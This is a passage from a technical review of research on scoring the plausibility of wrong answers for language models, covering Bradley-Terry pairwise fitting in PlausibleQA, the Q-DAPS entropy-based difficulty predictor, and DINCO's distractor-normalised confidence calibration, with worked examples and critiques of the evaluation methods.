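The decimals contain less information than they seem to. A Bradley-Terry fit uses only each candidate's total number of wins from the verdicts, a property that *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) uses to derive the model. PlausibleQA compares every pair equally often, so the fit ranks the candidates by their win totals and gives equal strengths to candidates with equal totals. Each candidate takes part in 18 verdicts, so its total can take 19 values, from 0 to 18, compared with 20 for the multiples of five from 5 to 100.

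The comparisons spread the candidates out more, because the ten win totals must add up to 90 and the model can't rate everything at 10 or 15. But they lose information about how plausible the list is as a whole. If the verdicts are consistent, the totals are 18, 16, 14 and so on down to 0, whatever the question. The top candidate then gets 18 whether it is a plausible wrong answer, such as New York for the capital of the USA, or only the least implausible of ten implausible guesses. A listwise score can differ between these cases, even if it is rounded to the nearest five.

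Taking the majority of three runs discards more information, since a 2–1 preference counts the same as a 3–0 one. Counting all three votes would have given win totals out of 54 and kept some record of how close each comparison was, without any extra runs.

The average scores are consistent with this loss. The listwise scores average 31.05, while the pairwise scores average 48.21, close to the middle of the scale, as expected from scores that mostly rank candidates within a question. But Mozafari and colleagues don't explain how they converted the fitted strengths to a scale of 0 to 100, so the conversion may have affected the average.

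### Why the starting values should not matter

A converged fit should give the same result wherever it started. The log-likelihood is concave in the logarithms of the strengths, so it has at most one maximum once the overall scale is fixed. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, proves that both the standard update and a faster one converge to that maximum from any starting point, if it exists.

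The first two rows of the table should also match, because Plackett-Luce is the same as Bradley-Terry for pairs, as Fang, Han and colleagues note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (2026). The differences in Pearson correlation and KL divergence could come from reporting strengths in one row and their logarithms in the other. Spearman's correlation isn't affected by such changes of scale, and it is 0.62 in both rows. But it rises to 0.65 in the third row, so if Mozafari and colleagues calculated it separately for each question, the new starting values must have changed the order of some candidates.

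One possible reason is that the fit stopped too early. The standard update converges slowly, and Newman's alternative is more than a hundred times faster in some cases.

Many questions may also have no peak, as happens when one candidate wins all 18 of its verdicts. Perfectly consistent verdicts always produce such a candidate, so the fit is more likely to fail when the model's preferences are more orderly. Without a peak, the reported values depend on where the fit started and when it stopped. Some software returns an error instead of a result. choix's *Introduction using pairwise-comparison data*, a tutorial for a Python library, has an example with four items, each of which beats the next. The default fit stops with an error after 100 rounds.

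A third possibility involves ties. Suppose candidates A, B and C have listwise scores of 80, 40 and 20, and each pair splits its two verdicts evenly. The best fit gives all three the same strength. Starting from the listwise scores, the standard update approaches that result like this:

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| 1 | 54.5 | 40.0 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 46.6 | 42.6 | 42.1 |
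| 3 | 44.5 | 43.4 | 43.3 |

The comparisons contain no preference, yet the candidates stay in their listwise order after every round, so the Spearman correlation with the listwise scores is 1. After ten rounds the gaps between their scores would be far too small to matter, but they would still produce the same ranking. This would fit the earlier table, where the new starting values changed Spearman's correlation by 0.03 and the other two measures by only 0.01.

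Mozafari and colleagues report neither a stopping rule nor a penalty, so their paper doesn't show which explanation is right. They released the verdicts, so anyone could check whether the 0.65 holds by refitting them from equal starting values, with a small penalty to ensure that a peak exists.

There is a more transparent way to combine the two kinds of score, which is to put the listwise scores into the penalty:

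$$\ell(s) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i (s_i - m_i)^2$$

This penalty pulls each score *s_i* towards *m_i*, the logarithm of the candidate's listwise score, rather than towards zero as the usual penalty does. The fit has a single best set of scores, and *λ* sets how much weight the listwise scores get. Researchers could choose *λ* by testing which value best predicts human preferences.

### The comparison with human judgement

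Mozafari and colleagues also compared the model's verdicts with people's. They took 100 questions with five pairs each and divided them into two sets of 50, with three evaluators for each set. The evaluators saw the correct answer, as the model had, and looked up any answers they didn't know. They chose the more plausible candidate in each pair, and the majority choice became the standard. The last column of the table converts the published percentages to whole numbers of pairs.

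| Items | Agreement with the human majority | Implied number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.06% | 148 of 170 |
| Medium | 81.21% | 134 of 165 |
| Hard | 69.09% | 114 of 165 |
| All | 79.2% | 396 of 500 |

Random choices would give 50% agreement, so the model's choices clearly reflect something that people recognise as plausibility. The drop from easy to hard items is also unlikely to be due to chance, even though each group has only about 33 questions. "Hard" here seems to mean that the correct answer is obscure, as measured by views of its Wikipedia page. Agreement may fall because the model or the evaluators have less information about obscure subjects, or because the candidates really are closer in plausibility.

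The paper doesn't report how often the evaluators agreed with each other, so 79.2% is hard to judge. Suppose each pair has one answer that most people would find more plausible, and each evaluator independently picks it 80% of the time. Even a model that always picked that answer would agree with the majority of three evaluators in only 89.6% of pairs.

The check also doesn't test the refinement, because it covers the individual verdicts and not the fitted scores, and the evaluators' choices were never compared with the listwise scores. The published Spearman correlation of 0.62 between the pairwise and listwise scores leaves a wide range for how often the listwise ranking matches people. For scores with a bell-shaped distribution, that correlation means the two rankings put about 72% of pairs in the same order. If the pairwise ranking matches people in 79% of pairs, the listwise ranking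 could then match them in anywhere from 51% to 93%.

Later evidence is less favourable to pairwise comparisons. The 2026 paper by Mozafari and colleagues shows all the verdicts for a TriviaQA question about a snooker player nicknamed "The Grinder", and many of them contradict each other. The paper also reports that listwise scores predicted question difficulty better than pairwise ones.

### Using the wrong answers to test models

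If the scores measure plausibility, high-scoring candidates should mislead other models more often than low-scoring ones. Mozafari and colleagues tested this on 1,000 of the questions, first by giving multiple-choice tests to eight models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. The options for each question were either its three most plausible candidates or its three least plausible, plus either the correct answer or "None of them".

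The eight models, which included Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models as well as Llama ones, were less accurate when the wrong options were the more plausible ones. This is good evidence for the ordering, because it means the scores capture plausibility for more than one model family. But separating the three most plausible of ten wrong options from the three least plausible is an easy test, and the listwise scores might do equally well.

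Accuracy also fell when "None of them" replaced the correct answer. Mozafari and colleagues see this as further evidence that the candidate answers are convincing, but part of the drop probably comes from the option itself, since Kadavath and colleagues found a similar effect with ordinary exam questions.

The second experiment measured robustness, meaning how well a model rejects wrong answers to questions that it can answer correctly. Five models saw one candidate at a time and answered "Yes" or "No" to whether it was correct. A model's score on a question is the share of the total plausibility that belongs to the candidates it rejected:

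$$R(q) = \frac{\sum_{c} P(c)\,\chi(c)}{\sum_{c} P(c)}$$

*P(c)* is the plausibility score of candidate *c*, and *χ(c)* is 1 if the model rejects it and 0 if it accepts it. Rejecting one highly plausible candidate can therefore count for more than rejecting two less plausible ones. If three candidates score 80, 50 and 20, a model that rejects only the first gets 80/150, or 0.53, while one that rejects only the last two gets 70/150, or 0.47.

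A model that answered "No" to everything would get a perfect score, because the test never shows it a correct answer. This makes comparisons between models unreliable. The success rate is the share of questions that a model both answered correctly and rejected the wrong answers to. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had the highest rate at 46.2%, compared with 34.3% for Llama 3.1 70B and 36.4% for Qwen 2.5 72B. It may be better at spotting errors, but it may also just answer "No" more readily. Including the correct answer among the candidates would help to distinguish these explanations.

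Mozafari and colleagues also found almost no correlation between robustness and two measures of ordinary accuracy (−0.28 to 0.10), and they conclude that robustness is an independent quality. But they probably calculated these correlations across the five models, and with so few, even a correlation of 0.8 could easily have been chance.

Comparing the same model's answers at different levels of plausibility gives firmer evidence. Mozafari and colleagues grouped the candidates by plausibility score (up to 33, 34 to 66, and above 66), and the models rejected the less plausible candidates more reliably. A general tendency to answer "No" can't explain that pattern, since it would apply to all three groups.

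### Scores without any right answers

These experiments support using the scores to rank wrong answers by how convincing they look. They can't test whether a higher score means a higher chance of being correct, because every candidate in PlausibleQA counts as incorrect. If the listwise scores were treated as probabilities, their expected calibration error would be 0.31, because they average 31.05 and accuracy is zero in every bin. The pairwise scores would have an error of 0.48, and scoring every answer 0 would give an error of 0. AUROC is undefined because there are no correct answers to rank against the incorrect ones.

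The errors of 0.31 and 0.48 rule out treating a score of 80 as an 80% chance of being correct, or assuming that answers scored at 80 are right more often than answers scored at 40. They are not a flaw in the scores, which were never meant to be probabilities of being correct. Testing whether higher-scored answers are right more often would require lists that include the correct answer without marking it, and prompts that don't reveal it.

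## Using the spread of plausibility scores to predict which questions models get wrong

Plausibility scores for wrong answers may still help to predict errors if they show how hard a question is. Mozafari and colleagues (2026) introduce a method called Q-DAPS (Question Difficulty based on Answer Plausibility Scores), which scores a list of wrong answers and measures how evenly plausibility is spread among them. They hypothesize that a question is hard when many wrong answers look about equally plausible, and easy when only a few stand out.

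### From a list of wrong answers to a difficulty score

Llama 3.3 70B first writes up to 20 wrong answers and gives each a plausibility score of up to 100, using nearly the same prompt and checks as PlausibleQA. "Candidate answer" again means a wrong answer, and the prompt includes the correct answer.

The second step lowers the scores of well-known candidates. A candidate's popularity is the number of views of its Wikipedia page from 2015 to 2024, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, or zero if it has no page. If *P_i* is the plausibility score, the corrected score is

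$$P_i' = P_i\,(1-\alpha\,\mathrm{Pop}_i)$$

where *α*, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. One of the paper's examples asks for the father of modern behaviourism, who is John B. Watson. B. F. Skinner is the most plausible wrong answer, with a score of 80, but his popularity is 0.89, so with *α* = 0.5 his score drops to 44.4. The less famous Albert Bandura drops only from 70 to 56.9 and overtakes him.

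The last step turns the corrected scores into shares of the total and calculates their entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread. Dividing by the largest possible entropy for *N* candidates gives a difficulty between 0 and 1:

$$p_i = \frac{P_i'}{\sum_j P_j'}, \qquad D = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log_2 p_i}{\log_2 N}$$

Suppose four candidates have corrected scores of 80, 10, 5 and 5. Their shares are 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, and the entropy is 0.258 + 0.332 + 0.216 + 0.216 = 1.02. Dividing this by the maximum for four candidates, log₂ 4 = 2, gives a difficulty of 0.51. Scores of 30, 25, 25 and 20 have an entropy of 1.99 and a difficulty of 0.99.

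For the 20 candidates in the behaviourism example, the difficulty is 0.92 with or without the popularity correction. Moving Skinner below Bandura changes the order of the candidates but hardly changes the spread.

### What the spread leaves out

Turning scores into shares of their total discards how high the scores were. Four candidates get a difficulty of 1 whether they all score 5 or all score 90. But when they all score 5, the model has given every wrong answer a low score, which would normally suggest an easier question.

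A single high-scoring wrong answer causes the opposite problem. If John Adams scores 90 as the third US president and three other wrong answers score 5 each, the difficulty is only 0.41, even though one convincing wrong answer is enough to mislead a model. The list excludes the correct answer, so a low difficulty can't show that the model ranks the correct answer first.

The spread may predict errors because a model that knows a subject well can tell wrong answers apart, while a model that knows little about it gives them all similar scores. The spread would then measure how well the scoring model knows the subject, and other models may tend to lack the knowledge it lacks.

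### The test on ten models

Mozafari and colleagues took 2,000 questions from each of four datasets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, MuSiQue (where each question requires several linked facts), and QASC (elementary science questions). They had ten models answer the questions, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4, and graded each answer by a majority vote of three other language model calls. All ten models are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

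The main measure was Cohen's *d*, where a higher value means a clearer gap in accuracy between questions rated easy and those rated hard. A negative value means models did better on the questions rated hard.

| Source of the difficulty score | MuSiQue | QASC | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability (Flesch-Kincaid) | −0.54 | 0.15 | −0.42 | −0.27 |
| Wikipedia popularity | −0.03 | −0.32 | 0.15 | −0.27 |
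| Difficulty stated by Llama 3.3 70B | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| Ease of retrieving relevant passages | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B's uncertainty about the correct answer | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Average plausibility of the candidates | −0.22 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Q-DAPS | 1.09 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.75 |

Q-DAPS did best on all four datasets. It beat average plausibility, which measures the level of the scores but ignores their spread, so the spread is more useful than the level. Mozafari and colleagues did not test combining the two.

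Asking for a difficulty rating worked badly. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes a similar result from a graduate economics exam, where a model's own rating of a task poorly predicted whether it would succeed. The uncertainty baseline was stronger, but Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2024), in *How Hard can this Question be?*, developed it for reading-comprehension questions, so this may not be its best use.

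The results also depend on the model that writes and scores the candidates. When Llama 3.1 8B did both, *d* was 0.55 on MuSiQue and between 0.25 and 0.39 on the other datasets. This fits the idea that the spread reflects the scoring model's knowledge, although a smaller model may also write worse candidates.

Six people answered 240 of the questions in multiple-choice form, and all six were more accurate on those that Q-DAPS rated easy. When they judged the difficulty themselves, they agreed with about 70% of Q-DAPS's "easy" labels and 74% of its "hard" ones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

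### Why a large *d* does not mean good predictions

To calculate *d*, Mozafari and colleagues split the questions at the median difficulty and measured each model's accuracy on both halves:

$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{easy}} - \bar a_{\text{hard}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{\text{easy}}^2+\sigma_{\text{hard}}^2)/2}}$$

The averages *ā* and standard deviations *σ* are taken over the ten models, not the questions. Suppose the models average 65% on the easy half and 55% on the hard half, with a standard deviation of 10 points in each. Then *d* is 1, which is "strong" on the paper's scale. But someone who predicted that models would get every easy question right and every hard one wrong would be correct only 55% of the time, compared with 60% for someone who always predicted a right answer.

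The value also depends on which models are included. If their accuracies had a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 10, the same gap on the same questions would give a *d* of 2.

The second measure, a rank correlation, also hides the variation between questions. Mozafari and colleagues grouped the questions by how many of the ten models got them right, from none to all ten, and averaged the difficulty scores in each group. They correlated these eleven averages with the number of successful models. The correlation was −0.96 on Natural Questions, −0.90 on MuSiQue, −0.88 on TriviaQA and −0.62 on QASC. If the averages fell steadily from 0.90 to 0.80, the correlation would be −1, even if the scores of individual questions ranged from 0.5 to 1 in every group.

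Neither measure therefore shows how well Q-DAPS predicts errors on individual questions. AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, would show that, and researchers have reported it for other methods. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on models' activations from before the models answered mathematics problems. The probes predicted success with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.85, depending on the model and how it answered. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) reports results for small open models on free-answer questions. Length-adjusted token entropy had an AUROC of about 0.72 on TriviaQA but only 0.50 to 0.57 on Natural Questions.

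Another suitable test would compare each question's difficulty score with the share of models that fail it. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* for several signals from a single model, which they left out of the group used to measure difficulty. On two sets of mathematics problems, the best-known token measure, average entropy, had correlations of only 0.24 and 0.26 with difficulty. Inconsistency among the model's answers to seven rewordings of the same problem had correlations of 0.53 and 0.56. They cite Q-DAPS but did not test it.

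The same study shows why a general difficulty score may not suit a particular model. When Bao and colleagues split their eight reference models into two groups of four, the groups' difficulty rankings correlated at 0.85 on one set of problems but only 0.52 on the other.

### Settings chosen on the test questions

Q-DAPS has two settings, the strength of the popularity correction (*α*) and the number of candidates. Mozafari and colleagues searched 2,020 combinations of 101 *α* values and 20 candidate counts, and chose the best one separately for each dataset and each measure. On TriviaQA, for example, *d* was highest with *α* = 0.88 and 6 candidates, while the rank correlation was strongest with *α* = 0.48 and 12 candidates.

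The paper mentions no separate questions for making these choices, so the published figures are probably the best results on the test questions themselves. That would make Q-DAPS look better than it would on new questions, an advantage most of the baselines lacked because they had nothing to tune.

The advantage probably doesn't come from tuning alone. With one pair of settings for all 8,000 questions (*α* = 0.52 and 8 candidates), *d* was still 0.81. These settings were also chosen using the test questions, but a single pair is much less able to fit chance patterns across so many questions. Pooling the datasets may also have raised *d*, since a method can score well by separating MuSiQue questions from trivia, which is generally easier.

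Tuning is a bigger problem for the evidence on the popularity correction. The correction raised *d* on all four datasets, from 0.89 to 1.09 on MuSiQue, 0.56 to 0.80 on QASC, 0.88 to 0.94 on Natural Questions and 0.65 to 0.75 on TriviaQA. A significance test on these four differences gave *p* = 0.036, but the search included *α* = 0 (no correction), so the best corrected version should never do worse than the best uncorrected one. Better evidence for the correction is that it beat the best uncorrected version at most values of *α* on the pooled questions.

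It is unclear why the correction helps, since there is little sign of a popularity bias in the scores to remove. Mozafari and colleagues found that models tend to list popular candidates earlier, but found no significant correlation between popularity and plausibility scores. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, also found the two largely unrelated, with correlations below 0.24.

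Popular wrong answers may matter most. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT about films, songs and basketball players. Depending on the subject, roughly 40% to 70% of its wrong answers were more popular than the right ones. Lowering the scores of these answers could hide a real source of error. However, when Abdallah and colleagues replaced random wrong options with more popular ones in multiple-choice questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 58.7%, but Llama 3 8B's hardly changed (44.9% and 45.5%). Abdallah's team suggests that some famous names are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question.

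### Listwise scores beat pairwise ones

Mozafari and colleagues also compared three ways of scoring the candidates, using 250 questions from each dataset. These are the values of *d*:

| Scoring method | MuSiQue | QASC | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 0.00 | 0.62 | 1.10 | 0.56 |
| Pairwise, with a Bradley-Terry fit | 1.11 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Listwise | 1.43 | 1.20 | 1.15 | 0.91 |

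Listwise scoring did best on every dataset, and the rank correlations show the same pattern. It also needed by far the fewest prompts, with one successful prompt per question. Pairwise scoring would have needed 400 per question, or about 3.2 million for all 8,000 questions.

All four listwise values are higher here than on the full 2,000 questions, where they ranged from 0.75 to 1.09. Choosing among 2,020 combinations on only 250 questions would inflate them, because chance patterns are stronger in small samples. But it should inflate the values for all three methods, so it doesn't explain why listwise scoring did best.

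This result counts against the claim that pairwise comparisons refine plausibility scores, at least for uses that depend on the spread. As in PlausibleQA, perfectly consistent verdicts produce the same set of win totals for every question, so eight close rival answers get the same spread as one strong rival and seven absurd ones. Any difference in spread between questions must come from contradictory verdicts, which may reflect close rivals but may also reflect order bias or mistakes.

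The comparison does not test whether pairwise verdicts rank the candidates better. Entropy depends only on the set of shares, so swapping the scores of Adams and Monroe would leave the difficulty unchanged. Pairwise scores could therefore rank wrong answers well and still predict difficulty badly. But PlausibleQA argued for them on the grounds that they capture subtle differences in plausibility, and here the rounded listwise scores captured those differences better.

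Pointwise scoring beat pairwise scoring on three of the four datasets but failed completely on MuSiQue. When Llama judged each candidate alone, it often gave most of them a score of one, which is almost certainly the bottom of the 100-point scale. For a TriviaQA question about a snooker player, such scores produced a difficulty of 0.56, whereas a list of ten with most candidates tied at the top would have a difficulty of at least 0.78. The pointwise prompt includes the correct answer, so the model may have just marked each wrong answer as wrong. The listwise scores for the same question took more distinct values, but the total was shared more evenly among the candidates, which gave a difficulty of 0.99.

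### Without the correct answer

Anyone who wants a warning about a new question doesn't yet have its answer. Mozafari and colleagues therefore also ran Q-DAPS with a prompt that leaves the correct answer out:

| Value of *d* | MuSiQue | QASC | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in the prompt | 1.09 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Correct answer withheld | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

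The lower row is the right one for judging the method as a predictor. It still beats every baseline outside Q-DAPS, including the uncertainty method, which itself needs the correct answer.

Withholding the answer also changes what the difficulty score means, because the model can now list the correct answer. In the Alaska example, the difficulty fell from 0.99 to 0.75 once Denali National Park was on the list. Mozafari and colleagues treat this as a distortion. But a score of 100 for one answer and much lower scores for the others is a sign of confidence in that answer, which is a sensible reason to rate the question as easier. However, the difficulty falls in the same way if that answer is wrong.

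### Skiing events and Aristotle Onassis

Mozafari and colleagues describe two patterns in which the difficulty score and the models' results disagree. In one, the score is high but every model answers correctly. Their example is the Winter Olympics question, where several of the supposedly wrong skiing events were also right. Six candidates had plausibility scores between 0.88 and 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 1. These close scores made the question look hard, but it was easy because it had many good answers.

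Other measures of uncertainty have the same weakness. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Llama 3.1 70B was right 48.0% of the time on questions with one correct answer and 61.7% on questions with six. Its average confidence, measured by agreement among samples, fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. A system that sends low-confidence questions to a human reviewer would therefore waste some of the reviewer's time on questions with several correct answers, which the model is more likely to get right.

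In the other pattern, the difficulty score is low but every model answers incorrectly. For example, the official answer to a TriviaQA question about Aristotle Onassis's original nationality is "Turkish". "Greek" had a plausibility score of 0.74 and the other candidates scored much lower, so Q-DAPS rated the question as easy. All ten models answered "Greek". Mozafari and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the official answer, which is based on his birthplace. But the formula would give the same low difficulty score if the official answer were beyond dispute and all ten models repeated a popular misconception.

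## Correcting confidence in one answer by scoring its rivals

Q-DAPS rates a whole question, but people usually want to know how far to trust one answer. Rival answers can help with that too, because if a model gives several incompatible answers about as much confidence as its own, that confidence is little evidence that its answer is correct.

A language model with little information about the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan might assign a 60% probability to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate prompt, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. At most one of these claims can be true, so the two probabilities should add up to no more than 100%, but they add up to 120%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, use this example to introduce DINCO (Distractor-Normalized Coherence), which lowers the confidence in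 an answer according to how much confidence the model gives to rival answers.

### Suggestibility

Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute the excess to suggestibility, meaning that a model with little information about a subject becomes more confident in a claim because the claim is in the prompt. Someone who has never heard of Kang could reasonably treat a question that mentions 1980 as weak evidence for that year. But if the model itself generated 1980, the year's presence in the prompt adds no evidence.

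In a test for the effect, Qwen3-8B produced ten answers to each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions. P(True) was measured for each answer in a separate prompt, and the results were added up, with an adjustment for duplicates. The total should not exceed 1 if only one answer can be right. On average, it was higher for questions the model got wrong than for those it got right, although for some of the wrong ones it was close to zero because the model rejected every candidate. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern on SimpleQA.

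So the total is informative about errors, but the experiment doesn't show that mentioning a claim causes the excess. The same pattern would appear if the model's scores measured plausibility instead of probability, since many wrong answers to an obscure question can be plausible. DINCO's correction is the same under either explanation.

People's probabilities also add up to too much. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each hypothesis *A* has a support *s*(*A*), the strength of the evidence for it, and its judged probability against an alternative *B* is

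$$P(A,B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}$$

When people compare an answer *A* with "not *A*", they tend to overlook some of the answers that "not *A*" includes, so they give it less support than they would give those answers separately. Suppose four answers each have a support of 1, and people judging any one of them count only half the support for the other three. Each answer then gets a probability of 1/(1 + 1.5) = 40%, and the four add up to 160%.

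In *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997) told 115 people that a student majored in one of four social sciences and named a course the student had taken. Participants estimated the probability of each major. Only 7 gave probabilities that added up to 100% or less. The totals were higher when the course was statistics, which suits all four majors, than when it was French literature.

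The parallel with language models is loose. In people, the total grew with evidence that favoured every hypothesis, whereas Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute the inflated total in models to a lack of knowledge. But support theory also predicts that people give the original hypothesis a lower probability when the alternatives are spelled out, and DINCO has a similar effect through arithmetic.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that earlier models' judgements broke the rules of probability in systematic ways that resembled people's. Newer models do better, at least when the prompt contains the evidence. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, records such as the inspection log of a faulty pump. Potash asked for the probability of each possible fault in a separate prompt,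 and for every model the typical total was within 0.02 of 1. Unlike in the birth-year case, however, each prompt listed all the rival answers, and the models didn't have to recall any facts.

Potash also compared each model's direct estimate of an outcome, such as the pump failing within 30 days, with the estimate implied by its own probabilities for the separate faults. Within every model, a larger gap between the two estimates tended to go with a larger error in the direct one (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). But the implied estimate was closer to the truth than the direct one in only 39% to 49% of cases. An inconsistency can therefore be a sign of error without being a guide to correcting it, so a correction such as DINCO's must be tested separately.

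### Dividing by the total

Write *f*(*c*) for the confidence that a model reports in a claim *c*, and *g*(*c*) for the confidence it would have without suggestibility, which nobody can observe. DINCO assumes that suggestibility multiplies confidence by a factor *β*, and that *β* is about the same for every answer to a question because judging them draws on the same knowledge. It also assumes that the unobserved confidences in a complete set of mutually exclusive answers add up to 1. It follows that

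$$\sum_{c} f(c) \approx \beta \sum_{c} g(c) = \beta, \qquad g(c) \approx \frac{f(c)}{\beta}$$

The correction therefore divides each answer's confidence by the total. In the birth-year case the total is 1.2, so each year drops from 60% to 50%. If four more years also got 60%, the total would be 3.6 and each year would drop to 17%.

When the total is below 1, dividing by it would raise confidence. Suppose 1980 gets 60% and two other years get 5% each. The total is 0.7, so 1980 would rise to 86%, even though the model may have low confidence in every year on the list. DINCO therefore treats any total below 1 as 1, which leaves the 60% unchanged.

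The model generates the rivals itself. Wang and Stengel-Eskin use beam search, which produces distinct answers by extending several of the most probable partial answers at once. For commercial models that provide only a few top token probabilities, they approximate this by having the model complete answers that begin with different likely tokens. If a service returns only text, they prompt the model for a list of guesses. The prompts don't include the right answer, so a rival may be correct.

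Some rivals repeat each other or are compatible with the main answer, and counting them in full would make the total too high. A small separate model, trained to judge whether one statement implies or contradicts another, supplies two weights. Write *E*(*a*, *b*) for the probability it gives that *a* implies *b*, and *X*(*a*, *b*) for the probability that *a* contradicts *b*. For a rival *c* in the list *C* and a main answer *c*₀, the uniqueness weight *u* and the contradiction weight *v* are

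$$u(c) = \Bigl(\sum_{d \in C} E(d, c)\Bigr)^{-1}, \qquad v(c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[X(c_0, c) + X(c, c_0)\bigr]$$

The uniqueness weight makes two wordings of the same rival count as one. The contradiction weight removes rivals that could be true together with the main answer. The full divisor is

$$\beta = \max\Bigl(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_{c \in C} f(c)\,u(c)\,v(c)\Bigr)$$

Here is a made-up list for the birth-year question, with 1980 as the main answer:

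| Answer | Confidence | Uniqueness | Contradiction | Adds to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 (main answer) | 0.60 | – | – | 0.60 |
| 1990 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 |
| The year 1990 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 |
| The 1980s | 0.60 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1975 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |

The total is 1.50, so confidence in 1980 drops to 0.60/1.50 = 40%. Without the weights, the total would be 2.70 and confidence would drop to 22%.

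When Qwen3-8B was asked what Carla kept in her cello case in the James Bond film *The Living Daylights*, it answered "a gun" with a P(True) of 1.00. But it also gave 1.00 to a bomb and a stash of drugs, and 0.99 to a jar of pickles. The weighted total was 5.91, which cut its confidence in "a gun" to 17%. The official answer is a machine gun, so the correction may have penalized an answer that was nearly right.

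### Averaging with self-consistency

DINCO's last step averages the divided confidence with self-consistency:

$$f_{\text{DINCO}}(c_0) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{f(c_0)}{\beta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,f_{\text{SC}}(c_0)$$

Self-consistency here counts the main answer along with the samples. If two of five further samples also give 1980, self-consistency is 3/6 = 50%, and DINCO's confidence in 1980 is 45%.

The reason for averaging is that a model's answers often conflict with its judgements of them. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) report that ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, then answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. GPT-4's answers and judgements matched 76% of the time across five kinds of task. They matched 95% of the time on trivia questions, but there the model only had to recognise which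 of two answers it had written as the correct one. Wang and Stengel-Eskin set a harder test, with ten candidates per question. The answer that Qwen3-8B was most likely to write also had the highest P(True) on only 592 of 1,000 questions.

### Gains on SimpleQA and TriviaQA

Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested two commercial models on 914 SimpleQA questions. Self-consistency used ten samples, while DINCO used five samples and five rivals. "Division only" leaves out the averaging step.

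| Source of confidence | GPT-4.1, ECE | GPT-4.1, Brier | GPT-4.1, AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash, ECE | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.547 | 0.549 | 0.644 | 0.409 | 0.617 |
| Ten guesses with probabilities | 0.338 | 0.337 | 0.632 | 0.535 | 0.566 |
| Sequence probability | 0.263 | 0.255 | 0.800 | 0.098 | 0.773 |
| Self-consistency | 0.220 | 0.252 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 0.748 |
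| Division only | 0.164 | 0.222 | 0.729 | 0.105 | 0.662 |
| DINCO | 0.089 | 0.183 | 0.786 | 0.088 | 0.762 |
| Division only, without token probabilities | 0.213 | 0.270 | 0.607 | 0.208 | 0.595 |
| DINCO, without token probabilities | 0.161 | 0.251 | 0.605 | 0.079 | 0.697 |

For GPT-4.1, DINCO removed most of the calibration error and ranked answers better than self-consistency did, though sequence probability ranked them about as well as DINCO. Wang and Stengel-Eskin report that DINCO's ECE was on average 0.092 lower than that of sequence probability, but the difference was 0.174 for GPT-4.1 and only 0.010 for Gemini.

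Averaging seems to help partly because errors in the two scores cancel. If self-consistency and the divided confidence had both been too high throughout for GPT-4.1, their average would have had an ECE of about 0.19. The actual ECE was 0.089, so one score must often have been too low where the other was too high. The errors may not cancel for another model. For Qwen3-1.7B on TriviaQA, the divided confidence alone had an ECE of 0.084, and averaging it with self-consistency raised the ECE to 0.177.

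DINCO did better in the other TriviaQA tests. With Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-32B, it had the lowest ECE of any method tested, between 0.044 and 0.121. For Qwen3-32B, division alone gave a higher ECE than plain P(True) (0.194 against 0.153), probably because it lowered confidence too far. Averaging the result with self-consistency reduced ECE to 0.065.

Removing the weights raised the ECE of division alone from 0.171 to 0.358 for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, and DINCO's from 0.097 to 0.130. It also lowered DINCO's AUROC from 0.879 to 0.810. This is probably because a model that knows the answer also produces rewordings of it. If "Thomas Jefferson", "Jefferson" and "President Jefferson" each get 100% and all count in full, confidence in a correct answer drops to 33%.

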